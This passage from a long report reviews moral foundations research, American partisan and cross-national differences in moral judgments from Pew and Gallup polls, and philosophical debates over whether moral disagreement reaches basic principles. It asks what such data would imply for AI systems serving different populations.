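Relevance items ask people to describe their own moral reasoning, which they may not know well. Someone could sincerely rate disgust as irrelevant and still condemn a disgusting act. Judgment items come closer to measuring people's moral verdicts, but those verdicts are very general. Neither type presents a case in which two concerns conflict.

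### Liberals and conservatives

Moral foundations theory became famous for its account of American politics. In 2009 Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek reported, from large American and British samples, that liberals based their morality mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives gave all five foundations similar weight. In *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, Castilla-Estévez (2026) explains that this seemed important because the two sides will struggle to understand each other if liberals don't regard loyalty, authority and purity as moral matters at all.

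The finding is easy to exaggerate. In one study from *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes*, about 700 participants scored an average of 4.0 for care and 2.9 for authority. Conservatism correlated at −0.24 with care and 0.50 with authority. If those relationships are linear, a person one standard deviation to the left of the average would score about 4.1 on care and 2.4 on authority, and a person two standard deviations to the right would score about 3.7 on care and 3.9 on authority. Conservatives in this sample therefore differed from liberals mostly by caring more about authority, and only slightly by caring less about suffering.

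The largest test of the political pattern is *Moral foundations and political orientation*, a meta-analysis by Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021). It combined 89 samples, with 33,804 people in total, and added 192,870 visitors to YourMorals.org, the theorists' own website. Liberals again scored higher on care and fairness, and conservatives scored higher on loyalty, authority and purity. The differences were larger on the website than elsewhere, partly because its visitors were unusually interested in politics.

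The people who argue about politics most are a poor guide to how far apart two parties' voters are, because the differences among ordinary citizens may be very small. *Liberals vs Conservatives*, a set of course notes, quotes the meta-analysis as finding that all the associations were "close to zero" in its representative samples and among the Black respondents in them. Kivikangas's plain summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that Black and Hispanic liberals and conservatives with little interest in politics did not differ at all on the foundations.

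### Outside the United States

More than half of the 89 samples analyzed by Kivikangas and colleagues came from the United States, so Castilla-Estévez collected data from outside the United States. His meta-analysis covers 175 samples and 96,851 people in 89 countries, Hong Kong and Taiwan. The pooled correlations were similar in size to those Kivikangas and colleagues found.

A correlation r can be turned into a Cohen's d by comparing people one standard deviation to the left of the political average with people one standard deviation to the right. Their average scores differ by 2r standard deviations, and the spread among people who share a political position is √(1 − r²), so

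d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

The last column of the table gives the range estimated to contain the true correlation in 95% of samples, based on the reported variation between them.

| Foundation | Correlation with conservatism | Cohen's d | Overlap | 95% range across samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.15 | 0.31 | 88% | −0.41 to 0.12 |
| Fairness | −0.24 | 0.50 | 80% | −0.51 to 0.06 |
| Loyalty | 0.28 | 0.59 | 77% | 0.00 to 0.52 |
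| Authority | 0.39 | 0.84 | 67% | 0.08 to 0.63 |
| Purity | 0.36 | 0.78 | 70% | 0.06 to 0.61 |

Even on authority, the left's and right's answers overlap by two-thirds. Comparing the left half of the population with the right half lowers d to about 0.65 and raises the overlap to 74%.

The ranges show that politics predicts each foundation better in some populations than in others. Conservatives almost always score higher on loyalty, authority and purity, though the gap ranges from negligible to very large. People on the left usually score higher on care, but less consistently. The same figures imply that in about one population in seven, people on the right score at least as high on care as people on the left.

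Some of this variation comes from the methods. Using the 30-item questionnaire instead of another scale raised the purity correlation by nearly 0.2, about half the pooled value. Visitors to YourMorals.org again showed larger gaps than other participants on every foundation except fairness. They answered in English wherever they lived, so many probably had some connection to the English-speaking world.

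Culture explained less of the variation between countries in how far left and right differed. They differed more on fairness in individualistic countries and less on purity in countries with traditional values, but none of the 17 cultural measures that Castilla-Estévez tested helped explain the results for care or loyalty.

Political labels also vary in meaning. Castilla-Estévez points out that politics in formerly communist Europe often sets nationalists and socialists against liberals who favour globalisation, while Taiwanese parties divide over relations with China. Kivikangas and colleagues found that the question's wording affected the result. People differed more on the binding foundations when they placed themselves between "liberal" and "conservative", and more on care and fairness when they chose between "left" and "right". Castilla-Estévez found no such effect in his larger set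 of countries.

Single-country studies have had mixed results. *Moral Intuitions and Political Orientations among Norwegian Voters* found support for the five foundations in a Norwegian translation of the questionnaire, and a clear divide between the individualizing and binding foundations. In New Zealand, conservatives scored lower on care and fairness, but the difference was so small that the researchers considered those foundations unrelated to ideology.

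### Equality and proportionality

Critics objected that the original questionnaire treated fairness as one thing. Some people think a fair outcome gives everyone the same, while others think it rewards people according to what they contribute. When Atari and colleagues revised the questionnaire, they split fairness into two foundations, equality and proportionality.

The researchers developed the new version with people from 25 populations. It has 36 items, six for each of six foundations, and people rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). For example, one equality item is "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income", and one proportionality item is "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money". The researchers dropped relevance items because they made scores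 less consistent and confused some users of the questionnaire.

Across 19 nations, equality and proportionality scores had an average correlation of 0.21, even though the two statements sound like opposites. The scores were unrelated in Belgium (−0.04) and moderately related in the United Arab Emirates (0.47). Many people apparently want both hard work to be rewarded and incomes to be more equal.

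Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality changes how to interpret the earlier finding that liberals care more about fairness. People on the left scored higher on equality, and people on the right scored higher on proportionality. The old fairness score was more closely related to equality, partly because of items such as one about rich children inheriting money while poor children inherit nothing. The earlier finding therefore partly reflected which kind of fairness the questionnaire measured.

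The difference between left and right was also modest. On a ten-point political scale, people at 3 scored an average of about 0.3 points higher on equality than people at 8. This is a standardized difference (d) of about 0.3, which means their scores overlap by 87%. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* describes proportionality as a bridge between left and right because both value it.

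When Atari and colleagues used all six scores together to predict political position, equality and authority mattered most and purity least. People who score high on purity also tend to score high on authority, so purity adds little once authority is known, even if left and right differ on purity. The analysis estimated a single average effect for all 19 nations, so it can't show whether the scores relate to political position the same way in each.

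In the United States, Ireland and New Zealand, scores for care and equality clustered together, and scores for the other four foundations formed a second cluster. In the other 16 of the 19 nations, scores for all six foundations formed a single cluster. The idea of two rival moralities, one for individuals and one for groups, may therefore describe some English-speaking countries better than it does most other countries.

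### How far populations differ

The 19-nation comparison included 3,902 people, about 205 per country, recruited through online panels to match each country's mix of ages and genders. The between-country shares below are new calculations from the published averages and standard deviations, with an allowance for sampling error. They are probably somewhat higher than the shares for single questions, because each score combines six answers.

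| Foundation | Lowest national average | Highest national average | Between-country share | Share without Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.03 (Japan) | 4.38 (Egypt) | 14% | 7% |
| Equality | 2.27 (Japan) | 3.56 (Egypt) | 10% | 7% |
| Proportionality | 3.14 (Japan) | 4.37 (Egypt) | 15% | 9% |
| Loyalty | 2.66 (Japan) | 4.42 (Egypt) | 19% | 13% |
| Authority | 2.67 (Japan) | 4.21 (Nigeria) | 17% | 8% |
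| Purity | 2.51 (Ireland) | 4.19 (Egypt) | 31% | 30% |

Purity is the only foundation on which countries differ greatly. Its share of 31% equals the average for questions about sexuality in the World Values Survey. The two probably match because the items that best measure purity concern chastity, virginity before marriage and sexual fetishes. Purity scores in Ireland and Egypt differ by a d of 2.1, and their distributions overlap by only 29%.

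On the other five foundations, much of the difference between countries comes from Japan. Without Japan, these foundations' shares fall to between 7% and 13%, which is typical of social attitudes.

Political camps differ on authority at least as much as countries do. The left and right halves of a population are 0.65 standard deviations apart in Castilla-Estévez's figures. Two nations chosen at random from the 19 in Atari's study would differ by about 0.5 on average, or 0.3 without Japan. Countries differ somewhat more than political halves on purity, by about 0.75 standard deviations compared with 0.6. These comparisons are rough because the political figures come mostly from older scales and include the inflated website data.

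Purity scores differ even more by religion than by nationality. Muslims averaged 3.94, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45, and these three categories accounted for 46% of the variation. But most of the Muslims came from Egypt, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so differences by religion are hard to separate from differences by region.

National averages also show some agreement about priorities. In all 19 nations, care scored higher than purity and proportionality scored higher than equality. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores depend on how the items are worded. Almost anyone can agree that caring for people who have suffered is a virtue, but wanting everyone to have the same income is a fairly extreme position. Milder equality items could have put equality above proportionality. The same problem affects the claim that conservatives give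 all the foundations equal weight.

The samples leave out people who could not complete an online survey. The Belgian and Swiss participants all answered in French, and the paper lists Spanish as the language of the Moroccan sample, so these three samples may not represent their countries well.

### Whether the scores are comparable

The original questionnaire often failed tests of measurement invariance. A study of its 20-item version in 27 countries concluded that scores were not comparable across countries. In a comparison of Iran and the United States, the questionnaire failed at all three levels of the test, including the configural level, which is the least strict. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, tested a Dutch translation of the 20 items on 1,496 students and could not reproduce the five foundations.

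Some of the evidence is positive. Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD*, found the five foundations in data from 30 societies, although individual items were more closely tied to their foundations in some cultures than in others. Atari and colleagues object that this study sorted the societies into just two groups, which could hide differences within each group.

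Atari and colleagues tested the revised questionnaire with a more lenient method called alignment. It looks for a solution in which most items work nearly alike across countries and a few differ clearly, then counts the exceptions. By a common rule of thumb, national averages are comparable if no more than 25% of the item settings are exceptions. At the scalar level, the exceptions were 5% for care, 11% for proportionality, 17% for authority and 22% for equality. Loyalty just passed with 25%, and purity failed with 40%.

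Countries differ most on purity, which is also the foundation whose scores are least comparable. The gap is very likely real, since surveys about particular sexual acts find one of about the same size. But the exact difference between two countries' purity scores is unreliable.

Passing the test does not rule out response styles that affect every item equally. Japan had the lowest average on five of the six foundations, including equality and proportionality. It seems more likely that Japanese people are reluctant to say a statement describes them extremely well than that they care less about everything the questionnaire covers.

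Researchers can correct for such habits by subtracting each person's overall average from their score on each foundation. PsyPost's *Researchers uncover different hierarchies of moral concern among liberals and conservatives* describes a study that did this. The adjusted scores showed more clearly than the raw ones that liberals put care and fairness first and conservatives put loyalty, authority and purity first.

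Applying the same correction to countries changes which ones look similar. Ireland's purity score is 0.8 points below its average for all six foundations, while Japan's is only 0.1 below and Egypt's is almost exactly at its average. Japan's raw purity score is similar to Ireland's, but its corrected score is closer to Egypt's. The questionnaire alone isn't enough to tell which comparison is right, because the correction also removes any real difference in how much people care about morality overall. Pew asked people directly about conduct in its survey, and Japanese people were the least likely to condemn pornography, so the raw scores are the better guide on that subject.

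Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) describe a plan to test a German translation of the questionnaire on about 1,200 people in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*. They will check the six foundations, measurement invariance and links to politics and religion. The plan contains no results.

### Politics and religion inside the items

Some items contain the political or religious views that researchers use the scores to explain. One purity item in the original questionnaire asked whether someone had acted in a way that God would approve of. Religious people would score higher on it, and so would conservatives in any country where they are more religious than liberals. Researchers who found weaker political patterns among Black Americans than among White Americans suspected that some items measured religiosity or racial identity as well as moral concern.

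Atari and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They removed the reference to God and tried to avoid wording with a political tone. They maintain that purity and religiosity really are closely related, and that the new items show this without assuming it. In a mostly American sample, the two still correlated at 0.72.

The new equality items seem more political than the old fairness ones. Four of the six are statements that people should have similar incomes or resources, and another is about anger at large differences in wealth. Equality scores had a correlation of 0.56 with support for redistribution, which is unsurprising because the two measures cover nearly the same thing. Using people's wish for equal incomes to predict whether they are on the left does little to explain why they are.

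The theorists' main defence is that the questionnaire is useful. The revised version accounted for 37% of the variation in 30 other measures, on average, compared with 30% for the original. Nearly all of those measures were also questionnaires, so the improvement doesn't show that the scores predict what people decide in a particular case. The theorists also say that they never regarded the list of foundations as final, and that liberty, honour and honesty are candidates for it. This openness is reasonable in a developing theory, but it makes the theory harder to refute. Supporters of a rival theory hold that all moral judgment rests on perceived harm.

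### From scores to verdicts

People can rate every moral foundation as important, but actual decisions often force them to choose. The study of moral trade-offs tested whether this makes a difference by giving participants both the original questionnaire and a task in which they had to weigh the foundations against each other. Each person's two rankings of the foundations correlated at 0.47 on average, which means that the rankings put any two foundations in the same order roughly three times out of four.

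The format also changed which foundation divided left from right the most. In the ratings it was authority, which correlated with conservatism at 0.50, compared with −0.30 for fairness. When people had to choose, it was fairness, at −0.47, compared with 0.39 for authority. An AI system that needed to know which concern should take priority in a conflict would learn more from the choices than from the ratings.

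People with different scores can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Kivikangas's summary cites research suggesting that liberals can best persuade conservatives to protect the environment by appealing to the purity of the land. Castilla-Estévez mentions a 2013 study in which liberals and conservatives relied on the same foundations when they judged influential people. Conversely, a Brahmin and an American Christian might have identical purity scores and disagree completely about whether a grieving son may cut his hair.

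The scores are most informative about a case when a questionnaire item closely resembles it. Suppose a teenager asks an AI system to help her hide a relationship from her parents. The authority items include one on obedience to parents, and the purity items include one on chastity. Egyptians average 4.2 on both foundations, while the Irish average 3.5 on authority and 2.5 on purity. A system serving Egyptians would therefore have more reason to refuse than one serving the Irish. But Egyptians also have the highest care score of the 19 nations, so they might want the system to help her if her parents were likely to hurt her, though we can't tell from the averages how serious the danger would have to be.

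The questionnaires are much less useful for an employee who is unsure whether to report a colleague's petty theft. The loyalty items are about loyalty to country, community and sports teams, not covering for a friend at work. One of the proportionality items is about feeling good when cheaters are punished, but people can agree with it without being committed to reporting cheaters. Comparing two populations' loyalty scores therefore may not reveal whether they would give the employee the same advice.

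## Left and right on concrete moral questions and in daily life

Moral foundations questionnaires cover broad concerns, and answers from the left and right overlap by two-thirds or more. An AI system serving conservatives or liberals would mostly face narrower questions, such as whether to help someone arrange an abortion. Two recent American polls covered particular acts, with published results broken down by party.

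*What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports Pew Research Center's results for 15 acts. Pew surveyed 3,605 adults in March 2025 and 8,937 in May 2025, and let them call each act morally wrong, morally acceptable or not a moral issue. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* covers 20 acts. Gallup telephoned 1,001 adults in May 2026 and offered only two answers, acceptable or wrong.

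### Where party majorities oppose each other

The table shows the five largest party gaps in Gallup's poll and six of the small ones. Most of the percentages come from the Miami Herald's *American Acceptance of Birth Control, Babies Outside Marriage Plummets* and from Arnold (2026), in *Gallup poll*.

| Act | Democrats who call it acceptable | Republicans who call it acceptable | Gap (points) | Opposed majorities? |
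|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 73% | 18% | 55 | Yes |
| Changing one's gender | 60% | 5% | 55 | Yes |
| Gay or lesbian relations | 81% | 35% | 46 | Yes |
| The death penalty | 33% | 76% | 43 | Almost certainly |
| Sex between teenagers | 54% | 16% | 38 | Yes, narrowly |
| Gambling | 66% | 55% | 11 | No |
| Polygamy | 17% | 7% | 10 | No |
| Medical testing on animals | 43% | 51% | 8 | Too close to tell |
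| Married people having an affair | 8% | 3% | 5 | No |
| Cloning humans | 7% | 4% | 3 | No |
| Cloning animals | 27% | 25% | 2 | No |

Gallup's party figures are imprecise. The margin of error is 4 points for the whole sample. If each party had about 300 respondents, the margin is roughly 7 points for one party's figure and 10 for the gap between the parties. Good Faith Media's *Gallup Poll Measures Moral Acceptability of Various Behaviors* reports that in 2025 the parties were 31 points apart on the death penalty and 62 apart on changing one's gender. A year later, the gap was 43 points on the death penalty and 55 on changing one's gender, but both changes could be due to chance.

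In Pew's larger surveys, most Republicans and most Democrats disagree on only three of the 15 acts. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that abortion (71% vs. 24%), homosexuality (59% vs. 20%) and viewing pornography (65% vs. 39%) are wrong. On average across all 15 acts, the parties differ by 18 points in the share who condemn an act, so their verdicts overlap by 82%.

The death penalty is not among the three, although it clearly divides the parties in Gallup's poll. In Pew's survey, 48% of Democrats called it wrong, 26% called it acceptable and 25% said it was not a moral issue. Gallup didn't offer that third answer, and many who would have chosen it apparently called the death penalty wrong instead. An AI system that followed the Democratic majority would therefore condemn executions if it relied on Gallup, but might not if it relied on Pew.

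Pew deliberately chose 15 acts that Americans argue about and left out murder and stealing, so the parties must agree more often on moral questions as a whole than on this list.

Republicans are stricter than Democrats on pornography, marijuana, divorce and doctor-assisted death, while Democrats are stricter on the death penalty, spanking children (35% against 12%) and being extremely rich (29% against 7%). This fits an experiment in *Harming Ourselves and Defiling Others*, in which conservatism predicted harsher judgments more strongly for acts people do to themselves than for acts they do to others. Drinking and contraception don't fit the pattern, since they are also personal matters but hardly divide the parties. Abortion doesn't fit neatly either, because people disagree about whether it harms someone else.

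### Two parties compared with two countries

Pew also asked about nine of the 15 acts in its 25-country survey, which allows a direct comparison. The last column shows the average gap between two countries across all possible pairs, calculated for this report from the national figures in Evans and colleagues.

| Act | Republicans who condemn it | Democrats who condemn it | Party gap (points) | Average gap between two countries (points) |
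|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having an abortion | 71% | 24% | 47 | 29 |
| Homosexuality | 59% | 20% | 39 | 31 |
| Viewing pornography | 65% | 39% | 26 | 20 |
| Getting a divorce | 33% | 13% | 20 | 17 |
| Using marijuana | 30% | 15% | 15 | 25 |
| Gambling | 33% | 24% | 9 | 22 |
| Married people having an affair | 93% | 88% | 5 | 12 |
| Drinking alcohol | 17% | 15% | 2 | 23 |
| Using contraceptives | 9% | 7% | 2 | 14 |

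The two American parties differ by 18 points on average, and pairs of countries differ by 21.5. On abortion, homosexuality, pornography and divorce, the parties differ more than a typical pair of countries does. On alcohol and contraception, the parties barely differ, while countries often do. The most distant countries are much further apart than the parties. Nigeria and Sweden, for example, differ by 91 points on homosexuality.

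In the same figures, Democrats are closest to Canadians, with an average gap of 5 points over the nine acts, and Republicans are closest to South Africans, with an average gap of 14 points. Each party therefore judges these acts more like a foreign country than like the other party. The South African match is loose, since 40% of South Africans condemn drinking and only 17% of Republicans do. Most of the nine acts involve sex, drugs or gambling, and the two parties might well be closer on questions about honesty or violence.

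It is unclear whether parties in other countries are this far apart, because Pew's report does not break down the other countries' answers by party. Castilla-Estévez found that left and right differ about as much on the moral foundations in other countries as in the United States. This suggests that the American parties may not be unusually far apart, but scores on the foundations do not predict well how people judge particular acts.

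Religion divides Americans more sharply than party does. Among White evangelical Protestants, 78% say abortion is wrong, compared with 11% of atheists, a gap of 67 points. Age also divides each party. Among Democrats, 48% of those under 30 say being extremely rich is wrong, compared with 15% of those aged 65 or over. Pornography is wrong according to 58% of the oldest Democrats and 32% of the youngest. The oldest Democrats are closer on this question to the youngest Republicans (60%) than to the youngest members of their own party, and a system that followed the Democratic majority would contradict most of the oldest Democrats.

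### What each side believes about the other

Americans think their political opponents accept acts that almost nobody accepts. Puryear, Kubin and colleagues (2024), in *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides*, asked 641 Democrats and Republicans whether they approved of six such acts: cheating on a spouse, abusing animals, embezzling money, committing tax fraud, imprisoning someone wrongfully and viewing child pornography. Fewer than 5% in each party approved, according to the researchers' summary in Scientific American, *People Overestimate Political Opponents' Immorality*.

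Another 700 people estimated how many members of each party approved. On average, they guessed 23% for the opposing party and 13% for their own. Much of the error is not partisan, since people also thought far too badly of their own side. Suspicion of opponents added about 10 percentage points.

Some respondents may have wanted to insult the other party more than to answer accurately. Puryear and colleagues offered half of the respondents a 50-cent bonus for estimates close to the truth. Guesses about opponents fell by only about 3 points, which could be due to chance. The bonus was small, but the result gives some reason to think that people believed what they said.

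A separate study of 346 people included homicide and asked a simpler question. About 9% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans called cheating on a spouse acceptable, while 38% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans thought the average political opponent would. These pairs of figures are not directly comparable, because the first gives the share who accept cheating and the second gives the share who think a typical opponent does. Since most people in both parties reject cheating, the second share would be zero if everyone were well informed.

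The mistaken belief is fairly easy to weaken. In a later experiment, participants expected to chat with a political opponent. Those who first learned that this person condemned all six wrongs estimated that 8.5% of the opposing party approved of such acts, while those who learned nothing about their partner estimated 15.4%. Hearing about only one of the six wrongs did not change the estimate. The researchers did not test how long the effect lasts.

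People also exaggerate how far apart liberals and conservatives are on broad moral concerns. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) gave the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire to 2,212 American visitors to a research website. Participants answered some parts as themselves and others as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would.

Participants knew which side cared more about each moral foundation, but greatly overestimated the difference. On the questionnaire's scale from 0 to 5, they thought a typical liberal and a typical conservative differed by 1.41 points on average. Actual liberals and conservatives differed by 0.57 points, and even people who placed themselves at the two ends of the political scale differed by only 0.98.

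Liberals exaggerated the moral differences between liberals and conservatives most, especially about compassion. On items about how relevant harm is to right and wrong, liberals expected a gap of 1.78 points, moderates 0.97 and conservatives 0.58, while the real gap was 0.57. Conservatives were much less accurate about authority. People even exaggerated the views of their own side, so hostility to opponents can't be the whole explanation. The conservatives in the sample were volunteers and may have known more liberals than most conservatives do, but Graham and colleagues checked the real differences against a nationally representative sample, and the exaggeration remained.

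Research on moral dilemmas shows a similar pattern. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews studies that separate how much people's judgments depend on consequences, on moral norms and on a general reluctance to act. Liberals and conservatives gave norms about equal weight, yet each side believed that its own members gave them more weight, and the perceived difference was medium to large (d between 0.45 and 0.83). Liberals were actually more sensitive to consequences, but neither side noticed this difference.

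*People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* found that both sides disparaged their opponents' intelligence more than their morality, so moral suspicion may not be the main thing partisans hold against each other. Political suspicion also exists outside the United States. In more than half of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, people who did not support the governing party were especially likely to say that their fellow citizens had bad morals.

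People who condemn the same acts in general can still disagree when they know who did what to whom. *Politics makes bastards of us all* (Hull, Warren and Smith, 2024) describes people as more forgiving of wrongdoers from their own party and more punitive towards opponents. *Mind the Gap* found that about 19% of Americans thought political violence could be justified. Support rose when the target belonged to the other party and fell when the target belonged to the respondent's own. An AI system that copied such judgments would treat two people differently for the same act because of their party, and systems serving the two parties would each favour their own side.

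### Moral events in daily life

In *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) asked people what had just happened to them, whereas polls and dilemmas use questions that researchers chose. They recruited 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada and signaled each of them by smartphone five times a day for three days, at random times between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m.

After each signal, participants said whether they had done, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. If so, they described it in their own words. The researchers sorted the descriptions into eight types, including the five original moral foundations.

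Participants sent in 13,240 reports, each covering one hour, and 28.9% mentioned a moral or immoral act. Moral acts (15.3%) were slightly more common than immoral ones (13.6%).

| Type of event | Share of moral and immoral events |
|---|---|
| Care or harm | 50.6% |
| Fairness | 13.9% |
| Honesty | 12.8% |
| Authority | 5.6% |
| Purity | 5.2% |
| Loyalty | 4.8% |
| Self-discipline | 3.8% |
| Liberty | 3.3% |

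Liberals mentioned fairness, liberty and honesty more often, and conservatives mentioned loyalty, authority and purity more often. The differences were small, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.18. At that value, the mixes of moral themes in the two groups' events overlapped by at least 82% if the groups reported similar numbers of events, or at least 81% if liberals reported twice as many as conservatives. Hofmann and colleagues call the difference "a matter of nuance rather than stark contrast".

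Purity, the foundation on which countries differ most, accounted for only about one event in 20. Half the events were about people helping or hurting each other, a subject that hardly divides left from right. This is some of the best evidence that the disputes in opinion polls are a small part of ordinary moral life.

The study does not directly show that liberals and conservatives judge the same event alike, because each person described different events. Two people could both report an act of care and disagree about whether it was right. The sample was also not representative. According to *Using Smartphones to Track Our Everyday Moral Judgments* (2014), the researchers found participants through Craigslist, Twitter and other sources. Participants reported about three times as many moral acts of their own as immoral ones, and they may have overlooked or hidden some of their failings.

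Later studies of the same kind are scarce. *Pragmatic Neuroethics*, which counts only a handful of earlier ones, asked people once a day about the previous 24 hours, in the hope that fewer interruptions would produce fuller accounts. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* compared people's estimates of how often they discussed moral issues with audio recordings of their daily conversations and with a large number of Facebook posts, and found little moral talk. This does not contradict the phone study, since people can notice an act without discussing it, but it suggests that asking people about morality makes it seem more prominent than it is.

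### Activists, sorting and decisive issues

Politics may still divide people more deeply than these averages suggest, first because committed partisans differ more than ordinary voters do and probably have more influence over what parties say and do. In Graham and colleagues' data, people at the two ends of the political scale were 1.7 times as far apart as liberals and conservatives in general.

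The Pew and Gallup polls show a similar pattern. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it, while Gallup reports independents separately. The party gap on abortion is 47 points in Pew's survey and 55 in Gallup's, and the gap on homosexuality is 39 points in Pew's and 46 in Gallup's. Gallup's gaps are probably wider partly because its party figures exclude less attached voters, though the two polls also used different question wording. All of this evidence is indirect, because people with extreme or firm views are not necessarily activists or officials.

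Puryear and colleagues examined 5.8 million tweets by 5,806 politically active Americans. In 2013, words such as "rapist" and "thief" were no more common in tweets about politicians and parties than in tweets about celebrities, but in later years they were more common in the political tweets. Someone who knew the other party only from such tweets could easily conclude that it had no morals. An AI system that learned a party's ethics from speeches and online arguments would likewise tend to overstate the moral disagreement between the parties.

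The second reason is sorting, in which people with the same opinions increasingly gather in the same party. Sorting can widen the gap between two parties without changing anyone's moral views or how much the country as a whole disagrees. Suppose half of a country condemns abortion. If two equally large parties have the same mix of opinion, the gap between them is zero. If everyone who condemns abortion then joins one party and everyone else joins the other, the gap is 100 points. The actual gap of 47 points is about halfway between these extremes.

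Puryear and colleagues cite research showing that Americans have become more sorted by party. This sorting would not change an AI system that served the whole country, but two systems that each served one party would act differently from each other more often.

The third reason is that counting shared verdicts gives every question the same weight. The parties agree about cloning animals and disagree about abortion, but hardly anyone chooses a candidate over cloning. A country also needs a single abortion law, so the two sides can't each follow their own views as they can on drinking. People who share a moral verdict may also disagree about what the state should do about it. According to Gallup, most Republicans want the federal government to promote moral values and most Democrats do not. Nine in ten Americans condemn affairs, but that agreement does not settle whether a government, or an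 AI system acting for one, should try to prevent affairs.

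## Whether the differences reach basic principles

Most Republicans condemn abortion and most Democrats do not, but polls do not show whether the two sides have different values or different beliefs about what an abortion does and to whom. The same question arises when Nigerians and Swedes disagree about homosexuality. Philosophers have tried to answer it by examining single cases closely, and psychologists have tried to answer it by designing experiments in which everyone agrees on the facts.

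### The test for basic disagreement

The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus observed that some people call good what others call bad. He concluded, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that nothing is good or bad by nature. That conclusion does not follow if the people are judging different things, or if one side is misinformed.

To show that a disagreement is basic, a researcher has to find two groups that judge the same act differently and then rule out explanations other than a difference in basic principles, such as different factual beliefs, different local circumstances, bias or poor reasoning. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a philosophy dissertation, calls these "defusing explanations". Philosophers who believe in objective moral truths and expect well-informed people to agree about them are drawn to such explanations.

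This test treats religious beliefs as factual beliefs. *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) describes how people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar think it wrong for a widow to eat fish. They believe fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, and that a widow who eats it will act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans who find the rule arbitrary don't share that belief, but they would presumably agree that insulting one's spouse is wrong. So the disagreement about widows is not about a basic principle, even though no experiment could settle whether the spirit takes offence.

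People who share the same principles can also have a basic disagreement if they weigh those principles differently. For example, two people may both value loyalty and honesty and know all the same facts, yet one would protect a dishonest friend while the other would report him.

### Hopi birds and southern honour

The philosopher Richard Brandt interviewed Hopi people in Arizona for *Hopi Ethics* (1954). Hopi children sometimes caught birds and tied them to strings to play with. The play was rough, and the birds seldom lived long. Many other Americans would have called this cruel, but one informant told Brandt that nobody objected.

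Brandt looked for a factual belief that could explain the difference. The Hopi did not think animals were incapable of pain, and he found no belief that animals were rewarded after death for their suffering. If anything, the Hopi considered animals closer to humans than most white Americans did. Brandt concluded that the two groups had a basic difference of attitude.

In *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008), John Doris and Alexandra Plakias proposed another case, the culture of honour in the American South, which expects a man to answer a serious insult, with violence if necessary. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen had sent employers across the United States letters from a fictitious job applicant with a criminal record. In one version, the applicant had killed a man in a fight after the man claimed in a bar to be sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him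 to step outside. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Southern employers responded more sympathetically to the killer than northern employers did, but both groups treated the thief alike.

The employers who received the first letter all read about the same fight, so they did not disagree about what had happened. Doris and Plakias considered several ways of explaining the difference away, including bias and irrationality, and found none convincing.

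But the difference could still be one of factual belief. Nisbett and Cohen trace the code of honour to herding communities with weak law enforcement, where a man who let an insult pass might soon lose his animals to thieves. A southerner who still believed that unanswered insults invite attack could share a northerner's principles and reach a different verdict. Sympathising with the applicant also doesn't mean approving of the killing, so the regions may differ only in how far they excuse it.

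Michele Moody-Adams had already made a more general objection, partly to Brandt, in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). She argued that an act gets its meaning from the way of life around it, so an outsider can't be sure that two cultures are judging the same thing. Playing with a captive bird may have meant something to the Hopi that Brandt's questions did not uncover. Some of his informants were puzzled by the questions and said they were hard.

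Brandt looked for the differences in factual belief most likely to explain the moral disagreement between the Hopi and their neighbours, and did not find them. This makes a basic difference in values more probable but does not prove it, because, as Moody-Adams rightly argues, no one can rule out every belief that might explain the disagreement. Anyone who claims that the two groups really agreed about values faces the same difficulty.

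### Harmless offences in Brazil and the United States

Experimenters can ask people directly about the beliefs that Brandt had to infer. Their debate began in 1987, when the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues reported that people in Bhubaneswar treated rules about food, clothing and sex roles as universal moral obligations. Americans considered some of the same rules mere conventions. Elliot Turiel, a developmental psychologist, replied with two colleagues that the Indians saw harm in acts that seemed harmless to Americans, such as a widow eating fish. In Turiel's view, morality everywhere concerns harm, rights and justice, and cultures differ in what they believe is harmful.

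Haidt and colleagues designed their 1993 study to answer this objection. They wrote stories about private acts that would offend people without hurting anyone. In one, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans the bathroom with it. In another, a son breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week. A family eats its dog after a car has killed it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. In a story given only to adults, a man has sex with a dead chicken before he cooks and eats it.

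The 360 participants came from Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre in the wealthy south and Recife in the poor northeast. In each city, the researchers interviewed 30 university students, 30 poorer adults of about the same age, and 30 children from each social class. They asked whether the act hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the participant, and whether someone should stop or punish the person who did it. They also described one country where people often did this and another where people never did, and asked whether both customs were acceptable. Participants who said one custom was bad were treating the act as wrong everywhere.

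The table shows the adults' answers, averaged over the five stories. The last column counts only cases where a participant said that nobody was hurt but the act would be bothersome to see.

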